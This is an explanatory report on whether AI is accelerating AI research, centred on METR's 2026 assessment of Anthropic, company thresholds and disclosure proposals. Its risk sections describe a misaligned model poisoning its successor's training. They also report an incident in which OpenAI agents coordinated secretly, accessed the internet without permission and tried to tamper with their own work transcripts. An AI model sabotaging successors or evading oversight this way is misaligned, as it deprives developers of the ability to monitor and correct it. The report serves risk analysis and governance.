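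If there is no crowding among researchers, Cunningham and colleagues' numbers fit this formula directly. Each ECI point makes further progress about 15.4 percent harder, and AI's additional help offsets about 9 percentage points of that, so the ratio is again about 0.59. Burtsev notes that the two papers reached their thresholds independently, but they do not provide two independent measurements, because he assumes the values of a, χ and σ to compare scenarios.

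His model adds the delay before an improvement leads to better research. If R is above 1, the extra progress can grow no faster than ln R divided by this delay, however many researchers and chips a company has. With an R of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the extra progress takes at least 1.9 years to double. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes more strongly, about the most extreme case, that capability can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each feedback loop quickly shrinks towards zero.

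Burtsev's scenarios also suggest that crossing the threshold need not be dramatic. Without feedback, his model takes 24 years to reach artificial general intelligence, a date he chose to match expert surveys, and another 72 to reach superintelligence. In his weakest feedback scenario, R never exceeds about 0.2, yet general intelligence arrives 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence 22 years earlier. In the next scenario, R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 for a while and falls again, and general intelligence arrives after 13 years. The dates depend on assumed values, but the gradual change from one scenario to the next is consistent with the multiplier, which is already large before the feedback strength reaches 1.

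Several companies together can also cross the threshold when none does so alone, because they copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and use one another's tools. For example, if three companies each have an internal strength of 0.59 and each gets 0.21 from each of the other two, the strength for the industry is 0.59 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 1.01. This example doesn't show that the real industry has crossed the threshold, because Cunningham and colleagues' return to research comes from progress across the whole field, so their 0.59 already includes some of what companies learn from each other.

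## METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback loop from mostly rough public figures. Anthropic has better figures, and it let METR study them in the autumn of 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff who worked on it think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guess AI accounts for about 80 percent of the increase.

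Both numbers are very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3-fold or 3-fold. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on agents and internal surveys. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to the consultant Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so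 the assessment relies on Anthropic's own test results.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models (codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) finished training between July and October. METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. Someone who tracks only product launches would miss several months of recent progress.

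Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive to share. Midway through the assessment, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

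METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions make METR's conclusions much harder for readers to assess, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's team disagreed about it, and so did Anthropic's researchers. An outside summary would be nearly as good as the data if the data had pointed clearly one way, but readers can't tell whether another competent team with the same access would have settled on 1.3-fold or 3-fold. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".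 It also notes that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

### How fast the scores rose

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That means Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a METR passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

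The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on how the index treats difficult tasks. If one model solves 98 percent of a benchmark and its successor solves 99 percent, the successor may be slightly better or far better, depending on how hard the last few tasks are. METR got accelerations from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold when it varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. This problem is getting worse because Anthropic's models now solve nearly every task in many of the benchmarks.

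When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. METR offers two possible explanations. If Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, the later rise looks larger than it was, and 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. If other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, including them distorts the comparison, and 1.9 is the better figure.

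One year of faster progress doesn't necessarily mean that the trend has sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic's recent models gain about 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 points a year before that. If the extra 14 points came from a single large step, such as the introduction of the larger Mythos models, next year's gain would fall back to about 15. If the underlying pace has increased, next year's gain would be about 29 again.

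Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. These models came after the jump with Mythos, so their scores make a one-time jump a poor explanation on its own. But dprkay finds that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the chart well. If that is right, the acceleration is real, but about a third of it came from the jump and will not recur.

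### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs were getting larger both before and after October 2025, so their size can explain the faster pace only if it grew faster after that date. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, while outsiders have to guess whether this happened.

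The 80 percent estimate has a weaker basis. METR calls it a guess, and Anthropic's staff do not agree on AI's share. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The estimate therefore applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole gain over the preceding year.

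It also implies that AI has less than doubled the pace. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one. AI then multiplies that pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

Most of this help goes to people who remain in charge of the work. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some experiments used to go undone because each took a day or two to code. With AI's help, people at Anthropic now try far more ideas. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration so far therefore reflects AI's use as an assistant and provides little evidence of how fast research would go without people, the case that Forethought modelled.

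Anthropic's staff give a much larger estimate for their own work. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's pace of progress. In its review of an earlier Anthropic survey in May, METR (2026) had warned that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

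A 12-fold uplift is consistent with a 1.9-fold acceleration. A 12-fold uplift makes research 3.9 times as fast with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, or 2.1 times as fast with its low exponent of 0.3, and overall progress speeds up by less than research does.

### The reasoning-model explanation

The best rival explanation, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, is that Anthropic's speedup may have the same cause as an earlier one at OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason at length before answering. The public ECI scores of its models then suddenly started to rise about twice as fast, and they kept rising at roughly that rate. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but in late 2025 their scores also suddenly began to rise faster, by a similar factor, with roughly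 steady growth before and after.

Nobody credited coding agents with the change in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough. And if agents doubled the pace at Anthropic in 2026, they should also have helped OpenAI, which uses them heavily. OpenAI's public scores show only the one acceleration. (The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI also has models that it has not released.)

Public data support part of this argument. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, including the ECI. Two separate trends fit the data best, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A change in training method can evidently produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found, even when AI systems contribute little to the research.

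METR accepts some of this. It lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, and the lower figure of 1.4-fold for all developers' models also suggests an overestimate. But METR still attributes most of the current pace to AI, and it saw Anthropic's internal measurements of progress in reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist did not.

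If late adoption of reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate in 2027. If AI caused it, the rate should increase again as the models improve, unless bottlenecks or diminishing returns cancel the gain. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which favours AI as the cause, but a few months of noisy data isn't enough to confirm it.

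### How fast efficiency would have to grow

METR itself writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising. Returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would probably have to increase remarkably. A rough calculation, which is not METR's, indicates how remarkably. It makes three assumptions:

- Scores rise by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute.
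- Training compute grew 4.5-fold a year both before and after October 2025.
- Algorithmic efficiency used to grow 3-fold a year.

The two growth rates are rough values for the industry, since Anthropic's own are not public. On these assumptions effective compute used to grow 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, it has to grow 13.5^1.9, or about 140-fold. Training compute still supplies a factor of 4.5, so efficiency has to supply the rest:

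140/4.5 ≈ 31-fold a year.

The requirement is very sensitive to the size of the acceleration:

| Acceleration of scores | Where the figure comes from | Yearly growth in efficiency needed | Doublings of efficiency, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 3.9-fold | 1.2 times as many |
| 1.4-fold | All developers' models included | 8.5-fold | 1.9 times as many |
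| 1.5-fold | Lower end of METR's interval | 11-fold | 2.2 times as many |
| 1.9-fold | METR's main estimate | 31-fold | 3.1 times as many |
| 2.8-fold | Upper end of METR's interval | 325-fold | 5.3 times as many |

Growth of 31-fold a year lies within Epoch AI's wide range for ordinary progress, but it is hard to reach through AI's help alone. Efficiency would have to double 3.1 times as often as before, which would take an 8-fold uplift at Redwood Research's exponent. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift that large only towards the end of the period. In March they reported 4-fold, which by the same arithmetic speeds up overall progress about 1.5-fold. The feedback strength of 0.59 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures is also too low, since even in the long run it gives only 2.4 times as many doublings.

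So one of the assumptions is probably wrong. The assumption that training compute grew at a constant rate is the best supported, because METR saw the data. If compute alone had caused the acceleration, compute would have had to grow 47-fold a year, and METR would almost certainly have noticed that.

Assuming a different earlier rate of efficiency growth doesn't help much either. If efficiency was already growing 10-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 300-fold a year, while an earlier rate of 1.5-fold reduces the requirement to about 8-fold. The lower rate would fit the suspicion that Anthropic's baseline period was unusually slow, but then much of the acceleration would be catching up.

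The assumption most likely to fail is that a tenfold increase in effective compute always adds the same number of points. It may add more now than when most of the gains came from pretraining, because developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model directly on tasks with automatic checks, and benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks. If it adds 1.5 times as many points, efficiency needs to grow only 6-fold a year to produce the same 1.9-fold acceleration. Efficiency would then double about 1.6 times as often as before, which a 4-fold uplift could more than explain.

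In that case, the acceleration on benchmarks is real, but it overstates how much faster the models are improving at everything else. METR also says the AECI may have overestimated the acceleration partly because it focuses on checkable tasks, but reports that the index has at times understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing its yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency before and after October 2025. METR saw historical data on that growth.

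### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied the day the assessment came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promises an analysis by Anthropic "in the coming weeks".

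His argument is convincing for particular training methods. It is weaker for totals, because a competitor who learns that efficiency grew 10-fold or 30-fold in a year still doesn't know how to achieve it. Brinsa also objects to the delay. If models help build their successors, outsiders would need to act in the months between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get any assessment at all, and he thinks Congress should subpoena the full version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so investors had reasons to want the redacted material too.

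### Shorter forecasts and their critics

The assessment surprised many people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

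METR compared two periods and found one increase in pace. The same data would fit a company that moved from one steady rate to another and stayed there. METR still sees a significant risk of further acceleration, because it found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

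Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's projection, separates the two questions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realized and is improving faster. He has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. His reasons follow the steps of the loop:

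- A moderate rise in ECI scores brought a large increase in research labour, so this step is much stronger than he had thought.
- The extra labour sped up progress about 2-fold without running into a shortage of compute. For Davidson this rules out the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck, but a milder one could still appear later.
- Some of the acceleration came from easier progress, as with reinforcement learning, and not from more research effort. The return to research may therefore be somewhat higher than he had assumed.

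Davidson also points out that people who think AI contributed little still need to update. They have to attribute the faster progress to a higher return to research, which also strengthens the loop. That reply works less well against nostalgebraist, because a new training method can bring one period of fast gains without making later improvements easier to find.

His second point also needs a qualification, because Anthropic's supply of chips changed. METR rules out *faster* growth in training compute, but the compute for experiments could still have grown a great deal at its ordinary rate. The assessment makes a severe bottleneck less plausible, though the year's progress doesn't rule one out.

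Others extrapolated Anthropic's automation index instead. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that if the index's current trend continues, Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The index can jump when the work itself changes little, which weakens this extrapolation.

Naam, who had put the loop far below the threshold, doubts that trends in benchmark scores reveal much about research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how employees actually use AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that the company's models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. He hardly uses data from Anthropic, because the company has not released anything as detailed. His criticism therefore doesn't refute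 METR's finding about Anthropic, which METR limits to well-specified tasks, but it is a good reason not to extend that finding to research as a whole.

METR published a further measurement on 20 November, this time of models that anyone can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

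## Company thresholds for AI-driven acceleration

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company counts automated AI research among the catastrophic risks it monitors, alongside the use of AI to make biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. All three companies set their thresholds themselves, and outsiders can rarely check whether a company has crossed one.

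### Why speed is a risk

Faster research means that any harm powerful AI can do could come sooner. In its primer of 30 November, AISI gives cyberattacks and the misuse of biology as examples, and warns that capabilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them or develop and test safeguards. Suppose a company needs two months to test a new model properly. Testing fills a third of a six-month generation but two thirds of a three-month one. A company in a hurry will be tempted to let the model start building its successor before the tests are finished.

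*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years and that this could compress years of progress into months. They cite estimates of Forethought's r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they don't think AI's help has reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion.

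The danger from acceleration depends on the threat. Cyberattack and cyberdefence are both mostly digital, so AI could speed up both. In biology, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. The order of advances also matters, because a model with dangerous biological skills is a problem at any pace if it arrives before the safeguards against misuse.

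Acceleration could also let one developer pull far ahead. If a company leads its rival by three months and then doubles its pace while the rival's stays the same, its lead a year later is 15 months of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues argue that companies, states and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A small lead in military research might become decisive, and a rival who expected that might attack first. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the lead could shrink again as methods spread.

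### Faults that pass to the next generation

Faults can pass from one generation of models to the next even if progress is no faster, because this risk depends on how much of the work AI does. Suppose a model grades training answers and scores confident-sounding ones too highly. The next model learns to sound confident, and if it then grades answers for its successor, it may make the same error. A person who wrote the grading rules and read the answers might have noticed the problem.

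According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned the British prime minister that even partial automation is dangerous, in a letter sent the day it published the primer. Once models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other models, and the errors those models miss can affect later generations of models. Anthropic's automated code reviewer, for example, would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

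A model could also cause such faults deliberately. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successor. People who no longer do the research would have fewer chances to notice the sabotage and would gradually lose the expertise to recognize it.

The paper cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that agents can evade oversight. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. Developers would look for inherited faults in the same kind of transcript, although this case did not involve one because the agents were not building a new model.

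### Whether frictions leave time to respond

The same paper also gives reasons for less alarm. AI may far surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society some warning. Even an AI system better than people at everything would have to wait for experiments, special materials and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research. AISI's letter adds reasons why AI research itself might slow down, including shortages of chips and data and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own.

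These frictions are good reasons to doubt that a faster research programme would transform medicine or manufacturing within months. They offer much less protection against cyberattacks, which need no factories, and they don't remove a fault that one model has passed to the next. The extra time they provide is also useful only to people who know they need it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge during development, before outsiders have a product to test. A company's own threshold may therefore provide the earliest warning.

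### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace.

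Anthropic notes that this is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. It applies the pace test as follows:

- It compares the current pace with two baselines, the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
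- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes such a doubling or expects one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then protect the model with strong security controls. A model reaches the Critical level if it is better than any human research scientist or causes a large and lasting increase in the pace of AI development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats the acceleration of AI research separately from its automation. Both companies revise these documents, so the levels may have changed.

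| Company | Test of ability | Test of pace | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Two years of baseline progress in one year | Plans for monitoring, security, alignment checks and reporting |
| OpenAI, Critical level (2025) | A superhuman AI research scientist | One generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards |
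| Google DeepMind (2025) | Could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger protection against theft, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

A company that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's pace test and might well meet Google DeepMind's, which has no numerical threshold, but it would be far below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical level. Development stops at OpenAI's Critical level, while Anthropic's threshold triggers a set of plans.

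Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic would record its critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. It would also do ambitious security research and systematically check its models' alignment by examining their internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Its own testers should become better at finding ways around its deployment safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined.

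None of these measures limits how fast the research goes. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This is understandable in a competitive market, but it makes the stricter measures dependent on rivals or governments.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but did not think the report supported it. METR said the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including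 its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. This proved the more important criticism, because the November declaration concerned the pace of research, not a model that could replace the researchers.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speedup in 2025, but considered AI a key factor in the faster trends continuing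 after that.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From one leading indicator in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. At that pace, one year's progress is only 11 days short of two years of baseline progress. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

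The public wording was therefore true but misleading, because a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The dispute was mainly about how openly Anthropic had described its uncertainty.

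Anthropic's later estimates were no more precise. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanies a model, gave a speedup of at least 1.5-fold in late September. A month later Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its filings with the American securities regulator changed quickly:

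- On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past. In this version it also expected that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed a line that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

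A day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

The declaration is still hard to evaluate. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

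Anthropic says it is still assessing the data and working out the implications. In a statement in ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said the analysis he promised will also cover new safety and security measures and the company's position under the policy. At the end of November, Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next pretraining run and a 14-day wait before new models help with capabilities research. These two steps slow the work a little, but neither is among the plans Zinner describes for the threshold.

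### Why the line is hard to apply

Much depends on the baseline. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after it. Suppose that because of new staff and better training methods, the company would now be gaining 18 points a year without AI. Suppose also that its best earlier period without much help from AI, perhaps in 2025, was equivalent to 20 points a year. The same 29 points can then give three different results:

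| Baseline | Points a year | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace before October 2025 | 15 | 1.9-fold |
| Pace expected today without AI | 18 | 1.6-fold |
| Fastest earlier period without AI | 20 | 1.45-fold |

Anthropic's policy uses the second and third baselines, which are the demanding ones. The third depends on how long a fast period must last to count as "extended". If Anthropic is right that AI did not cause the speedup in 2025, part of that speedup belongs in the baseline, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

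The attribution test looks easier to pass, because AI has to account for only a "substantial part" of the doubling. METR's guess of 80 percent is well above any ordinary reading of that phrase. But calculating the second baseline, today's pace without AI, requires an estimate of how much AI contributes to the current pace, so uncertainty about attribution affects that baseline too. Anthropic's own researchers disagree about how much AI contributes.

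No benchmark is precise enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold acceleration from a 2.03-fold one. METR's interval for the rise in Anthropic's scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had to prove that the pace had doubled before acting, it might still be arguing about statistics long after the doubling. Letting the company act on what it expects avoids this delay, but the decision then rests on forecasts that outsiders can't check.

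Delay is already a problem with observed data. The August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR's review of it appeared almost four months later, on 5 November. If Anthropic were working at twice its old pace, it would have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months. If a company were still accelerating, a review on the same schedule would be even further out of date.

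Unreleased models add to the delay. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August document revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5, until then the strongest the company had described. By the time METR published, Anthropic had finished training two more. AISI warns in its letter that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A company that checks a threshold only at each product launch can therefore miss the model that is doing the research.

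Finally, each company assesses itself. AISI notes that developers currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't verify whether they stay within that limit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did review that report, but with Anthropic's cooperation and subject to the company's redactions.

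### What companies could disclose

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reporting requirements. Existing laws and codes, they write, either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify what to report. Part of their list comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who need to know how research spending divides among people, experiments and AI workers to estimate the return to research. Companies publish some of the data:

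| Data | What it would help to show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending on people, experiments and AI workers | The return to research and the value of AI labour | Growth in agent use at OpenAI, but no full breakdown from any frontier company |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Whether research is getting faster | OpenAI's pretraining measurements; Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress |
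| Share of research that AI does | How close full automation is | Anthropic's index, OpenAI's success rates, Google's share of new code |
| Effects of limited chips, data and time | Whether acceleration can continue | METR's general conclusion about Anthropic, without the details |
| Internal use of models, its oversight and incidents | Loss of control and inherited faults | Risk reports and some incident reports |

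OpenAI has come closest to publishing part of the first item. According to Inc. Russia's summary of AISI's letter, each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days' worth of agent work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of 2026. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents would have cost about twice the researchers' pay in September, excluding the researchers' shares. If running the agents costs OpenAI half of what it charges, the two expenses are about equal. The figure for spending on experiments, probably the largest of the three expenses, is missing.

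Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI called on other companies to publish the perplexity of their base models, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. OpenAI also proposed using perplexity to pace the whole field. The figures would be useful to track over time, but perplexity alone would be a poor basis for limiting the field's pace because it doesn't measure what a model gains from later training.

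*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all the computing power it uses and publish how much goes to each purpose. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of the compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. The paper argues that its basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is precise enough to detect a change as large as the one in the example. The log would not show how much progress each chip-hour produced, which changes with better algorithms.

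Publishing more totals would still leave outsiders dependent on the company's own accounting. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test models before internal use or to work inside the companies. They compare this to American regulation of nuclear power and banking. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has made a similar commitment.

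AISI prefers to begin with voluntary standards and plans to publish drafts on monitoring advanced models, managing their risks and making automated research more transparent. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, argues that Britain should instead consider making transparency a condition of operating there. METR's experience supports part of his case, since Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.
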